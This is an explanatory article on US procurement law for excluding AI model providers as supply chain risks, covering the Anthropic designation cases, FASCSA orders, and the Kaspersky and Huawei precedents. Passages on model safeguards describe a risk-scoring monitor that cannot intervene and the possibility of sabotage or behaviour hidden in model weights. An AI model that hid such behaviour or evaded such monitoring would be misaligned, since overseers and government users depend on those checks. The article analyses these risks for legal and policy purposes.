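# What would make an AI model provider a supply chain risk under procurement law

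## What does it mean to exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk?

Excluding a supplier as a supply chain risk means formally barring it from some class of public contracts on security grounds. The exclusion is based on a legal finding by officials that someone could use the supplier or its product to spy on a government system, sabotage it, deny its use or manipulate it. The exact definition of supply chain risk differs by statute.

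Two American statutes matter most for artificial intelligence. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) lets the Secretary of War, called the Secretary of Defense until September 2025, exclude a "source" from national security systems. A source is a supplier at any level of the supply chain, and national security systems are the information systems a government uses for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives the head of any agency a similar power over "covered articles", which include most information technology, software and services among them.

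In March 2026 the Department of War used both statutes to designate Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, after a dispute over uses that the company's contract terms forbade. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under section 3252 in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November.

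### How a government buys technology

An agency can depend every day on a company with which it has never signed a contract. The company that signs with the agency, called the prime contractor, usually hires subcontractors, which hire their own, and each layer is called a tier. Software may also come through a cloud reseller, which runs other companies' products on its own machines and bills the customer for their use. Many agencies also order from shared catalogues, such as the Multiple Award Schedule, kept by the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing arm.

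AI models reach the US government by several of these routes. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department of War has run Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Other defence contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had built with its help. From July 2025, Anthropic also held a direct two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. Because a provider can supply an agency both directly and through other companies, cancelling the direct contract leaves the indirect supply in place.

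### Five ways to lose government business

"Blacklisting" is a loose word for decisions that differ a good deal in what officials have to find and how far the effects spread.

The mildest way to exclude a supplier is not to choose it. An agency compares offers and picks another because it is cheaper, better or on more agreeable terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* treats price and qualifications as attributes of the bid and responsibility as an attribute of the bidder. Losing on price or terms is therefore not a judgment on the company, which can compete again for the next contract. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could just not buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But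 an agency directly chooses only the companies it contracts with, and those contractors largely decide what they buy unless the agency intervenes.

Termination ends a contract that already exists. Anthropic (2026), in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, lists an agency's ordinary powers. An agency may terminate a contract "for convenience" when that is in the government's interest, even if the contractor is not at fault, or "for cause" when the contractor is in breach. It can also direct changes within the general scope of a contract, including changes to subcontracting, or negotiate with the prime contractor to remove a particular subcontractor. Anthropic offers the list as evidence that the Department had milder options, and it describes the law accurately. As an answer to the Department, it has a practical weakness, because these powers apply to one contract at a time. If hundreds of contractors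 have built the same model into their products, someone has to find and amend hundreds of contracts.

Just before awarding a contract, the contracting officer, who signs for the agency, may find that a bidder is not responsible. To make the award, the officer must positively determine that the bidder has adequate money, organisation and equipment, can meet the schedule, and has a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *General standards* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, generally bars an officer from failing a bidder solely because it lacks a relevant track record. This matters for AI because many providers are young companies. The judgement concerns the contract at hand, so a firm too small to build a billion-dollar system may still be responsible for a modest one.

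Agencies debar companies for misconduct. The grounds in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility* (2026) include fraud in obtaining a public contract, bribery, false statements and tax evasion. Even when a ground exists, the official can decide not to debar, and must weigh factors such as whether the company investigated itself, made restitution and disciplined the people involved. The company must show that it is now fit to do business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, officials can suspend a company when they only suspect a listed offence or when a prosecutor has brought an indictment. Both measures exist to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment".

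Officials can exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk even if it has done nothing wrong, because the decision rests on a forecast of what someone might do through the product. Under both statutes, they must also determine in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. This kind of exclusion overlaps with ordinary procurement tools. Anthropic lists four kinds of action that an agency can take under section 4713, and one is a determination that a company is not a responsible source. That determination can therefore reflect either weak finances or a fear of sabotage.

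Debarment and exclusion also differ in reach. A debarment normally takes effect across the whole executive branch, but it reaches only partway down the supply chain. Agencies may let existing contracts continue. The ban on subcontracts with a debarred company starts at $45,000 and exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items, which might well include an ordinary subscription to an AI model. A section 4713 exclusion binds only one agency, but it can bar the supplier from any subcontract for that agency's work. Exclusion may therefore do more harm than debarment to a company whose product is mostly sold as part of other companies' products.

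### How an exclusion reaches a company with no government contract

Larkfield, an invented firm with forty employees, makes a tool that summarises aircraft maintenance reports. It is a subcontractor to a large prime contractor that runs a maintenance system for the Department of War. When a mechanic asks for a summary, the tool sends the report to a model that Larkfield rents from a cloud reseller, which gets the model from its provider. The provider has no contract with the Department, the prime contractor or Larkfield, and may not know that mechanics use its model.

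The Secretary could also issue a FASCSA order naming the provider, which is separate from the single-agency exclusion under section 4713. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue these orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of War for the Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A standard contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023), extends each order to subcontractors.

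The clause prohibits the contractor from providing or using an excluded source's products or services in performing the contract. The prime contractor must check SAM.gov, a public government database, for new orders at least every three months. If a new order might affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means searching the information it already has, but it need not commission an audit. It must also include the substance of the clause in its subcontract with Larkfield, and Larkfield must do the same with its own suppliers, even for ordinary commercial products. Once the prime contractor learns that the summarising tool depends on the excluded provider, it has three business days to report the product and the supplier to the Department. Within ten business days of that report, it must describe what it did to prevent such use and what more it will do.

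An order issued after the agency has invited bids binds the contract only once the agency amends the invitation or modifies the contract, but the duty to report applies even before then. The contractor can ask for a waiver. If Larkfield doesn't get one, it has to replace the model in its tool and test the result, or lose the work. Either way, the provider loses a customer it may not have known about.

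Larkfield may keep using the same model for an airline, because the prohibition covers only its performance of the government contract. Within that contract, the plain meaning of "use" would include a coding assistant that Larkfield's programmers used to write the tool, even if the finished tool never calls a model. Small firms are least able to absorb such changes. ACT | The App Association (2026), a trade group for app developers, told the D.C. Circuit that the ban on Anthropic would impose a heavy burden on small businesses that supply software to the government. This forecast comes from an interested party, but it is easy to see from the clause how the burden would arise.

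A section 4713 exclusion would reach Larkfield in a less standard way. The agency can bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work, but the existing clause covers only FASCSA orders, so contractors have to learn of a single-agency exclusion some other way. In June 2026 the council that writes the federal purchasing rules proposed to close this gap. The Covington lawyers Cassidy, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* that agencies would identify such exclusions in the invitation to bid or post them on SAM.gov, and that contractors would have 72 hours to report a breach of any of the supply chain bans.

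### What a model provider supplies

A model provider is a company that trains a general-purpose AI model and supplies it, directly or through others. The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to produce answers. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights to bring the model's output closer to what its makers want. The weights determine what the model does, and whoever holds them can run it. When a model is connected to other software, it can also search files, run programs or carry out a long task with little supervision.

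Some customers send requests to machines the provider operates. Others use a model that the provider has handed to a cloud company or contractor to run for them. The provider's power over the model afterwards depends heavily on which arrangement the buyer has chosen.

Providers also limit how their models can be used, and both courts in the Anthropic case describe three layers of limits. Suppose a Larkfield mechanic asks the model to summarise a report on the explosive cartridges in an ejection seat. The model might refuse because it was trained to be cautious about explosives. A filter, which is a separate program that checks requests and answers, might block the exchange even if the model would have answered. Or the provider's usage policy, the contract terms on permitted uses, might forbid work on military equipment. In that case the mechanic could still get the summary, because the software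 doesn't prevent it, but Larkfield would be breaching the contract.

Once the model is in service, different parties control the layers. A learned tendency to refuse stays in the weights wherever the model runs. A filter is generally controlled by whoever runs the machines. A usage policy is enforceable only as a contract, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Department and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. The court also found that Claude Gov had a reduced version of the live safeguards, a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not intervene, and that Anthropic could not see the scores. Assessing whether a provider's restrictions endanger a military system therefore starts with identifying which layer they are in.

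Earlier security exclusions covered products such as routers and antivirus programs, which run on instructions that engineers wrote. An inspector with the source code can in principle trace what such a product does with a piece of data, and any secret access is also written into the instructions. Inspection is hard, and the vendor's next update can make the findings out of date. With an AI model, the code may be the same for a sound version and a sabotaged one, because the model's behaviour comes from its weights. Nobody wrote the weights line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell from them what the model will do in a given situation.

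According to the district court, cloud companies and the Department test Claude by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. The results are stronger evidence of how Claude handles the prompts tested than of how it handles others. They also go out of date quickly because, on the court's account, a new Claude model entirely replaces the old one and has to be evaluated again.

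The exclusion statutes define the danger by what a person may do to a system, whether an "adversary" under section 3252 or "any person" under section 4713. That definition is also hard to apply to learned behaviour. A model can depart from its makers' intentions, or repeat mistaken judgements from its training data, without anyone having planned it, so a failure at a critical moment may not be the act of any such person. Every large language model is opaque in this way, whoever trained it, so opacity alone gives an agency no reason to exclude one provider and keep another.

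An agency might be justified in finding that a provider is a supply chain risk because of the provider's foreign owners, its access to the model after delivery, behaviour hidden in the weights, or doubt about where the weights came from. It is harder to say whether a model's refusals or a provider's usage policy could ever be enough, because an agency that dislikes either can already buy from someone else.

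## What must the US government find before it excludes a supplier?

Three federal powers let officials exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk. Under each, officials must first establish that a particular kind of harm could happen and consider whether a milder measure would prevent it. The powers differ in whose conduct counts, what officials tell the supplier beforehand, and which court can review the decision.

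Section 3252 is the oldest, and began as section 806 of the defence authorisation act for 2011. Congress renewed it in the act for 2019, according to the law firm Wiley's *Recent Legislative Proposals Seek to Address Supply Chain Risks*. FASCSA then gave every agency a similar power in section 4713. It also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from across the government that can recommend orders covering many agencies at once. The power to issue those orders is in 41 U.S.C. § 1323 ("section 1323").

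### Two definitions of supply chain risk

The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* defines "supply chain risk" for section 3252, and its *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* defines it more broadly for section 4713. Another part of the Code applies the section 4713 definition to orders under section 1323 by cross-reference. Both definitions describe someone doing a certain kind of thing to a certain object, with a certain effect.

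| | Section 3252 | Sections 4713 and 1323 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they do | sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" |
| To what object | the design, integrity, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance of a national security system | the same stages in the life of a covered article, plus its disposition and retirement |
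| With what effect | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the article's function, use or operation, or the information on it |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The word plainly covers a hostile state, but one issue in the Anthropic litigation was whether it can also cover an American supplier in a dispute with its own government. "Any person" is much broader and includes the supplier, its employees, and any hacker who breaks into its systems.

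Both definitions start with deliberate wrongs. Sabotage is intentional by definition, and an unwanted function counts only if someone introduces it "maliciously". The catch-all verbs, "subvert" and "manipulate", are less clear. "Subvert" still suggests hostility, but people can manipulate a system with or without ill will. A court could give "manipulate" its broad everyday meaning, or could hold that the surrounding words limit it to acts resembling sabotage.

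Only the wider definition, in section 4713, explicitly includes data extraction. Suppose a provider secretly keeps copies of the prompts that an agency's analysts type. Section 4713 easily covers this, because the provider is extracting data to surveil the agency's information. Under section 3252, officials would have to argue that the copying subverts the operation of a national security system, and that the provider or whoever receives the copies is an adversary.

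The power to exclude a supplier also depends on what the government is buying. Section 4713 applies to "covered articles", which include "cloud computing services of all types", so it covers a model whether the provider or the agency runs it. An agency could invoke the section even if it used the model only to draft parking notices. To use section 3252, the Department of War must show either that the contract is for a national security system or that it is buying the model to include in one. A coding assistant that helps programmers but never becomes part of the system does not fit that description well.

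Both definitions use the words "so as to" to link the act to its effect. If those words refer to purpose, a provider's routine update that accidentally breaks a military planning tool does not create a supply chain risk. If they refer only to the result, the accident might count, although officials would still have to describe the update as subversion or manipulation. Neither definition sets a minimum probability, only that someone "may" act, so the protection against far-fetched cases has to come from the findings and procedures that each power requires.

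### Section 3252

Four officials hold this power: the Secretary of War and the secretaries of the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. A secretary must first consult procurement or other relevant officials, then determine in writing that protecting national security requires using the power to reduce supply chain risk, and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available. The secretary must also send the relevant committees of Congress a notice that summarises the risk assessment and explains why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Both the determination and the notice can be classified.

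Until December 2024, the Department's under secretary for acquisition and its chief information officer had to make a joint recommendation, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, that there was a "significant supply chain risk" to a national security system. The under secretary for acquisition also had to concur in the final determination. Congress then removed all of these steps, along with a rule that barred officials from delegating the decision below a service's acquisition executive.

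As a result, section 3252 no longer expressly requires anyone to find that the risk is significant. Someone must still write a risk assessment, because the notice to Congress has to summarise it, but the law no longer specifies who. One secretary can now decide after consulting others, none of whom can veto the decision.

Section 3252 gives the supplier no right to advance notice or a reply, so it needs no exception for urgent cases. Secrecy has a justification, because a warning could reveal how the government learned of the danger or give a saboteur time to act. But the secretary may never hear from the company best placed to correct a technical mistake about its own product.

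A secretary can also withhold the reasons for an exclusion after determining in writing that disclosing them would be a greater risk to national security than withholding them. The Department then tells the affected parties only as much as it needs to carry out the exclusion. Nobody can have the decision reviewed "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". A bid protest is a formal complaint about how an agency is awarding a contract. The wording could rule out only bid protests, wherever a company brings them, or it could rule out every lawsuit. This bar applies only if the secretary has limited disclosure.

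The exclusion itself must take one of three forms:

- rejecting a source that fails qualification standards meant to reduce supply chain risk;
- rejecting a source that gets an unacceptable rating for supply chain risk when the agency evaluates bids;
- refusing consent for a subcontract with a particular source, or directing a contractor not to consider that source.

An agency can reject a bidder for failing a standard only if it has set one, but it can keep a source out of subcontracts without a standard. Exclusion from subcontracts matters most for a model that reaches the Department inside other companies' products.

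### Section 4713

Any agency head, including the Secretary of War, can use section 4713. It defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252 does, but gives the supplier more protection.

Suppose a civilian agency's security staff discover that engineers at a model provider can read the agency's prompts, and that one engineer has been selling them. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly recommend a finding of "significant supply chain risk" in the procurement. The agency then sends the provider a confidential notice, with as much of the evidence as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The provider has 30 days to respond, and might report that it has dismissed the engineer and blocked its other staff from reading the agency's prompts.

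The agency head must consider that response and consult the agency's chief information security officer before making a written determination. The required findings on necessity and less intrusive measures are the same as under section 3252, and the provider's response bears directly on them. If cutting off staff access has removed the danger, and the agency can verify this, exclusion is hard to justify. The determination must also state whether it covers a single procurement or a class of them. Congress receives the recommendation, a summary of any risk assessment the officials reviewed, and an account of the less intrusive measures they considered.

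If the agency's head determines that an urgent national security interest requires faster action, the agency may exclude the provider before giving it notice or hearing its reply, but only to the extent that the urgency makes this necessary. It has 60 days from the determination to use the power, and it must tell Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, it must send the provider the notice, consider the reply promptly and change the decision where appropriate.

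The urgency exception lets the agency delay the notices to the supplier and to Congress, but it does not list the joint recommendation among the steps that can be delayed. The agency head must also still make the findings on necessity and less intrusive measures. On a plain reading, then, an urgent exclusion still requires the agreement of the agency's two senior officials and a complete written determination.

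Other limits, none of which are in section 3252, apply even without an emergency. An agency head can delegate the decision only to officials no lower than one level below the deputy secretary. The agency head must review every determination once a year and report to Congress on any use of the power. Foreign ownership alone cannot justify an exclusion. The power expires at the end of 2033.

### Orders recommended by the Council

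Under Section 1323, the Federal Acquisition Security Council investigates suppliers and recommends whether to exclude them, and three senior officials decide. *General Regulations* (2021), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out how the Council works. The Council's members come from at least twelve agencies and offices, including the FBI, the National Security Agency, the General Services Administration and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

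The Council can examine a supplier when a member proposes it, when an agency head asks in writing, or when it receives credible information from anyone else, which in principle includes a competitor. An exclusion by one agency may also lead to a wider one. An agency that has a reasonable basis to conclude that a substantial supply chain risk exists must share what it knows with the Council, including information about any action it has taken under section 4713.

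If the Council recommends an order, it must summarise its risk assessment, including any significant contrary evidence. Under the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, it must also discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were not reasonably available. The supplier receives notice and has 30 days to oppose the recommendation. Where practicable, the notice also describes steps that might persuade the Council to withdraw the recommendation. The Council has "sole and unreviewable discretion" over this description, so a supplier cannot demand to be told how to fix the problem.

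The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence each review the recommendation and the supplier's response, then decide whether to issue an order for their own part of the government. The Director's part includes systems for "sensitive compartmented information", which is especially closely held intelligence. A government-wide ban therefore normally takes three orders.

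Officials can issue two kinds of order. An exclusion order bars a supplier or product from government purchases. A removal order requires agencies to remove a product from systems that already use it, including systems that contractors run for them. Removal would usually be more disruptive for an AI model built into many tools, because each tool would need a replacement model and new tests.

Section 1323 has no exception for urgency. Unlike sections 3252 and 4713, it does not require the official who issues the order to make separate findings on necessity and milder measures. The Council analyzes milder measures, and the official acts on that analysis. The official must notify the supplier and Congress when issuing an order, and review the order at least once a year. An agency that depends on the banned product can ask for an exception if it has a compelling justification, such as harm to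 a critical mission, and must describe any alternative protections it would use.

### What the Council weighs

The Council's regulation, 41 CFR part 201-1, requires it to consider the following factors where they are relevant:

- what the product does, including the access that the product or its supplier has to data and system privileges;
- the setting in which the government uses or installs it;
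- the security, authenticity and integrity of the product and its supply chain, including any bundled software;
- the supplier's ability to produce and deliver the product as expected;
- ownership, control or influence by a foreign government, or other ties to one;
- the implications for government missions, national security and critical functions;
- threats to federal systems, and weaknesses that someone could exploit;
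- the ability of the supplier or the government to mitigate the risk;
- the credibility of the information about the risks of going ahead, of using alternatives and of mitigation;
- any transmission of data by the product to another country;
- anything else that would affect an assessment of supply chain risk, including the impact on an agency's work.

Several items on this list apply readily to AI models. Access to data is a concern when an agency sends prompts to a provider's machines. Authenticity and integrity would cover doubts about who trained a model's weights or later altered them. The list doesn't include refusals or contract terms, but an official could try to fit both under the ability to deliver "as expected" or the final catch-all.

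The regulation gives no weights or thresholds for its factors, so two officials could apply them to the same provider and reach opposite conclusions without breaking the rule. This flexibility lets the Council consider dangers from new technology that nobody foresaw in 2021, but it also makes the outcome hard for a provider to predict.

The factors are also broader than the definition of supply chain risk. A provider close to bankruptcy might be unable to deliver, but bankruptcy is not sabotage or manipulation. A model that often makes mistakes raises a similar problem. The Council can consider such facts when it judges how exposed the government is, but its orders exist "to reduce supply chain risk", and that term still refers to what some person may do to the product. If part of the definition is not met, other factors cannot make up for it, however many there are.

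### Challenging an exclusion in court

A supplier excluded under section 4713 or section 1323 can challenge the decision only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified. Section 1327 rules out bid protests and almost every other form of review. Section 3252 doesn't assign challenges to a particular court, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in a federal trial court, which is why two courts ruled on the same dispute.

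The D.C. Circuit must hold an exclusion unlawful if it finds the decision arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's legal authority or contrary to the required procedures. The exclusion also fails if it lacks "substantial support" in the record or in classified information that the government gives the court. Only the judges see classified evidence and certain other protected material, so the supplier may have to argue against reasons it has not read.

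The record contains what the deciding official relied on. For section 1323 orders, the Council's regulation specifically leaves out other material in the Council's files. The court would not ordinarily see an analyst's memo doubting the danger if the official never relied on it. The Council must summarise significant contrary evidence in its recommendation, which partly offsets this, but the Council decides what is significant.

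### How an exclusion gets into a contract

Under sections 3252 and 4713, an official can exclude a company only as part of a procurement that already addresses supply chain risk, usually through a specification, a factor for judging bids or a contract clause. Neither section lets the official simply blacklist the company. The Department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), known as DFARS, repeats this condition for section 3252 in subpart 239.73, under *Applicability*. Section 4713 also covers procurements in which the agency considers supply chain risk when deciding whether a bidder is responsible, and it lets the council that writes the FAR add other categories.

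Section 1323 orders reach contractors through FAR 52.204-30, which would require Larkfield's prime contractor to check SAM.gov and report an excluded model. The FAR Council (2023) introduced the clause in an interim rule, and according to the National Law Review, it must appear in all solicitations and contracts issued after 4 December 2023. If a contractor reports a banned product before the order is in its contract, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), from Covington's Inside Government Contracts, describes the report as "informational in nature". The article also notes that the agency can still terminate the contract, so contractors have good reason to replace the product anyway.

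The rules proposed in June 2026 would replace this clause with two broader ones. Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) explains that a company would, by submitting a bid, represent that it complies with both FASCSA orders and single-agency exclusions, unless it disclosed a problem. Only the prime contractor would have to check SAM.gov every quarter. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) points out that contractors would have to track both kinds of restriction.

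### The Acronis order

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first public FASCSA order nearly seven years after Congress passed the law. The order is against Acronis AG, which PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* describes as a Swiss-based cybersecurity company. It bars Acronis and its affiliates from all purchases by the intelligence agencies, and requires the removal of Acronis products from those agencies' systems and from systems for sensitive compartmented information.

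Law firms give different dates for the publication of the order against Acronis AG. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) gives 15 September 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) gives 18 September. The SAM.gov entry, which Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces, supports the earlier date because it lists 15 September as its creation date. It also gives an "active date" of 11 July and an indefinite term. The order was therefore active for about two months before contractors could find it in the public database.

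The order soon spread beyond the intelligence agencies. On 18 September, the General Services Administration told companies selling through its shared catalogue that the order would apply to their contracts too. Section 1323 requires the managers of such catalogues to help remove a supplier when the three officials' orders together amount to a government-wide ban. That had not happened here, but Inside Government Contracts observes that nothing in the rule explicitly stops other agencies from adopting an order voluntarily. A model provider that sells through the same catalogue could lose civilian customers in the same way, even if no official had found that its model endangered those customers.

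The Acronis order appears to be the only public FASCSA order so far. There may be unpublished ones, because the official who issues an order can choose not to publish it.

The public entry doesn't give the Director's reasons for excluding Acronis. It refers to a notice the company received and to an announcement on a classified intelligence network. The Director could not lawfully have relied on Swiss ownership alone, but other suppliers cannot tell which of the Council's factors was decisive.

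## Which criteria have been applied to telecoms and software vendors?

The Director of National Intelligence gave no public reasons for excluding Acronis, but officials have explained two older exclusions at length. In 2017 the United States removed products made by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from federal computers. Since 2018 the United States and several allies have restricted the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei. In both cases, officials worried mainly about the supplier's home government. The cases differ in what else officials relied on and in how closely anyone had examined the product.

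### Kaspersky

Antivirus software needs access to almost everything on a computer to find malicious programs. It can open, change and delete files, and the vendor updates it constantly over the internet. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Cir. 2018), Judge Tatel compared an attacker who exploits these privileges to a thief with a security guard's master key.

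In 2017 members of Congress began asking about Kaspersky's links to the Russian state. At one hearing a senator asked six heads of intelligence agencies whether they would install the company's software on their own computers, and all six said no. That September the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to remove Kaspersky software. She used a statutory power to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. She therefore needed only a reasonable suspicion, not proof that anyone had attacked through the software.

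DHS's *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The directive did not apply to national security systems, two of Kaspersky's services, or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, so an agency could comply fully and still run Kaspersky code. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before DHS made a final decision. Kaspersky Lab (2017) replied that it had no inappropriate ties with any government.

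In November a DHS official gave Congress three reasons for the directive. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence and other government officials. Russian law allowed the intelligence agencies to compel the company's help and to intercept communications crossing Russian networks. And antivirus software has broad access to any system it runs on.

The second and third reasons do not depend on the company's honesty. If Russia can compel Kaspersky to help, or can read its traffic without asking, then its managers' good faith does not protect its customers. An expert witness told a House subcommittee that Kaspersky could give Russia access to federal computers without any "willful complicity". The risk also depends on whether Russia would want to use such access, and the Director of National Intelligence had testified that Russia was a major cyber threat to the US government.

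Nobody had publicly proved that Kaspersky Lab had facilitated a breach. In its later complaint, the company pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that it ever had.

In December 2017, Congress closed the gaps in the DHS directive. Section 1634 of the defence authorisation act for 2018 bars every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or service that Kaspersky developed or provided "in whole or in part". The ban has no expiry date, and Kaspersky cannot get it lifted by changing its conduct.

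Kaspersky sued over both measures. It argued that section 1634 was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It mainly considered whether the ban reasonably served a purpose other than punishment, and held that it plainly did, because it protected federal computers. In the court's view, Congress did not have to wait for "empirically provable consequences". A "not insignificant probability" of compromise was enough, given how much damage an intrusion could do.

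Kaspersky also proposed milder measures: an expiry date for the ban, a condition that the company leave Russia, a ban on its products but not its services, or an ordinary debarment. The court found that each would either protect the government less or burden Kaspersky about as much. Debarment, for example, would have left installed copies in place and let contractors keep using the software in some federal work. When Kaspersky objected that other security companies did business in Russia, the court answered that the experts had warned Congress about Kaspersky and not about those companies.

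The Kaspersky ruling is the clearest judicial support for excluding a software supplier without proof of a breach, but it is narrow. The judges used the hearings only as evidence of what Congress had heard, and did not ask whether it was true. They also never examined DHS's evidence, because they dismissed the challenge to its directive without reaching the merits. Striking down the directive would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute stood. A legislature also has more latitude than an agency. An official who excludes a supplier under section 4713 needs "substantial support" in a record, and the ruling does not lower that standard.

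### Huawei and section 889

Congress restricted federal purchases involving Huawei equipment in section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019. *Section 889 Policies*, a government guide, explains the section's two parts. Since August 2019, Part A has barred agencies from buying anything that uses the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. Since August 2020, Part B has barred them from contracting with companies that themselves use the equipment in that way.

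The contract clause that applies the ban, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021), names five Chinese companies. It covers telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE for any purpose, and equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when used for security purposes such as guarding government buildings. The Secretary of Defense can also add any supplier that he "reasonably believes" China's government owns or controls, or that is "otherwise connected to" that government, which is much easier to establish than control.

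Part B applies whether or not the contractor uses the equipment for government work. If Larkfield's prime contractor used Huawei routers in its airline business, it could lose its federal contracts, although a FASCSA order would not apply to that business. But under the clause, contractors leave Part B out of their subcontracts, so Larkfield could keep Huawei routers in its own office as long as it did not build them into what it supplied.

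In section 889, Congress decided that Huawei was too risky, so neither the agency nor the contractor has to make a finding about Huawei's conduct or the quality of a particular device. The section still exempts telecoms equipment, including Huawei's, that cannot redirect users' data or make it visible. Huawei challenged the law as a bill of attainder, and a federal court in Texas rejected the claim in February 2020.

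The two statutory bans also differ in which products they cover. Section 889 covers telecoms and video surveillance, so a language model trained by Huawei would not obviously fall under it. A model trained by Kaspersky would fall under section 1634, which extends to any software. The rewritten *Part 40* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (2025) puts the procedures for section 889 next to those for FASCSA orders, but each set still rests on its own statute.

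### The British evaluation centre

Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei's products before it decided to remove them from its 5G networks. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed a high level of government security clearance. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, was to decide which products they tested. A board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on the work every year.

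The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) reports that the centre's staff of about 40 completed 42 product evaluations in 2019. One of their tasks was to establish "binary equivalence", which means showing that the program running in a network comes from the source code they inspected. Without this check, a supplier could show them one version and ship another. By the end of the year they had established binary equivalence for eight product builds, each as a special project.

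The inspectors found a good deal of poor engineering. Britain's four mobile operators ran five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each separately. Some fixed-line equipment had critical flaws in software exposed to users, and Huawei's fix introduced another major problem. Many circuit boards depended on an operating system that no longer had mainstream support. Replacement took 18 months to begin, and by December 2019 Huawei and the operators had dealt with only 17 per cent of the affected boards.

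The NCSC described the defects as "serious and systematic", and the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risk in the long term. The NCSC blamed weak engineering, which left openings for a range of attackers, and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. To its knowledge, nobody had exploited these flaws in Britain.

The reports show that a product can be seriously insecure without anyone having sabotaged it. They do not clear Huawei of the suspicion that China might use it, because a state can exploit an accidental flaw as well as a planted one, and an inspector may struggle to tell the two apart in badly written code. No other vendor in British networks went through a comparable public evaluation, so the reports cannot show how far Huawei fell behind its competitors.

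The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* credits Huawei with sustained progress on specific faults but finds no overall improvement. It also says that a contractual matter had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. The board attributed this to uncertainty about a new telecoms law, not to obstruction, but insisted that no contract should limit this choice. An inspection is much less useful if the supplier can influence what gets inspected. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* later reported that the government had stopped publishing the annual reports after 2021.

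In 2020 the United States tightened its export controls to stop Huawei from obtaining chips designed or made with certain American technology, and Britain decided to remove the company from its 5G networks. The UK government gave its formal reasons in October 2022, in its *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003*.

According to the notice, Chinese state actors had carried out cyberattacks on Britain, and the Chinese state could use laws such as its National Intelligence Law to make Huawei act harmfully, or to make its employees do so without the company's knowledge. Someone could therefore embed covert functions in the equipment. The notice next cites the evaluation centre's findings on quality. It also cites the American sanctions, which had made the equipment harder to check because Huawei was turning to "unknown and untested" tools and components, and which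 could interrupt maintenance without warning.

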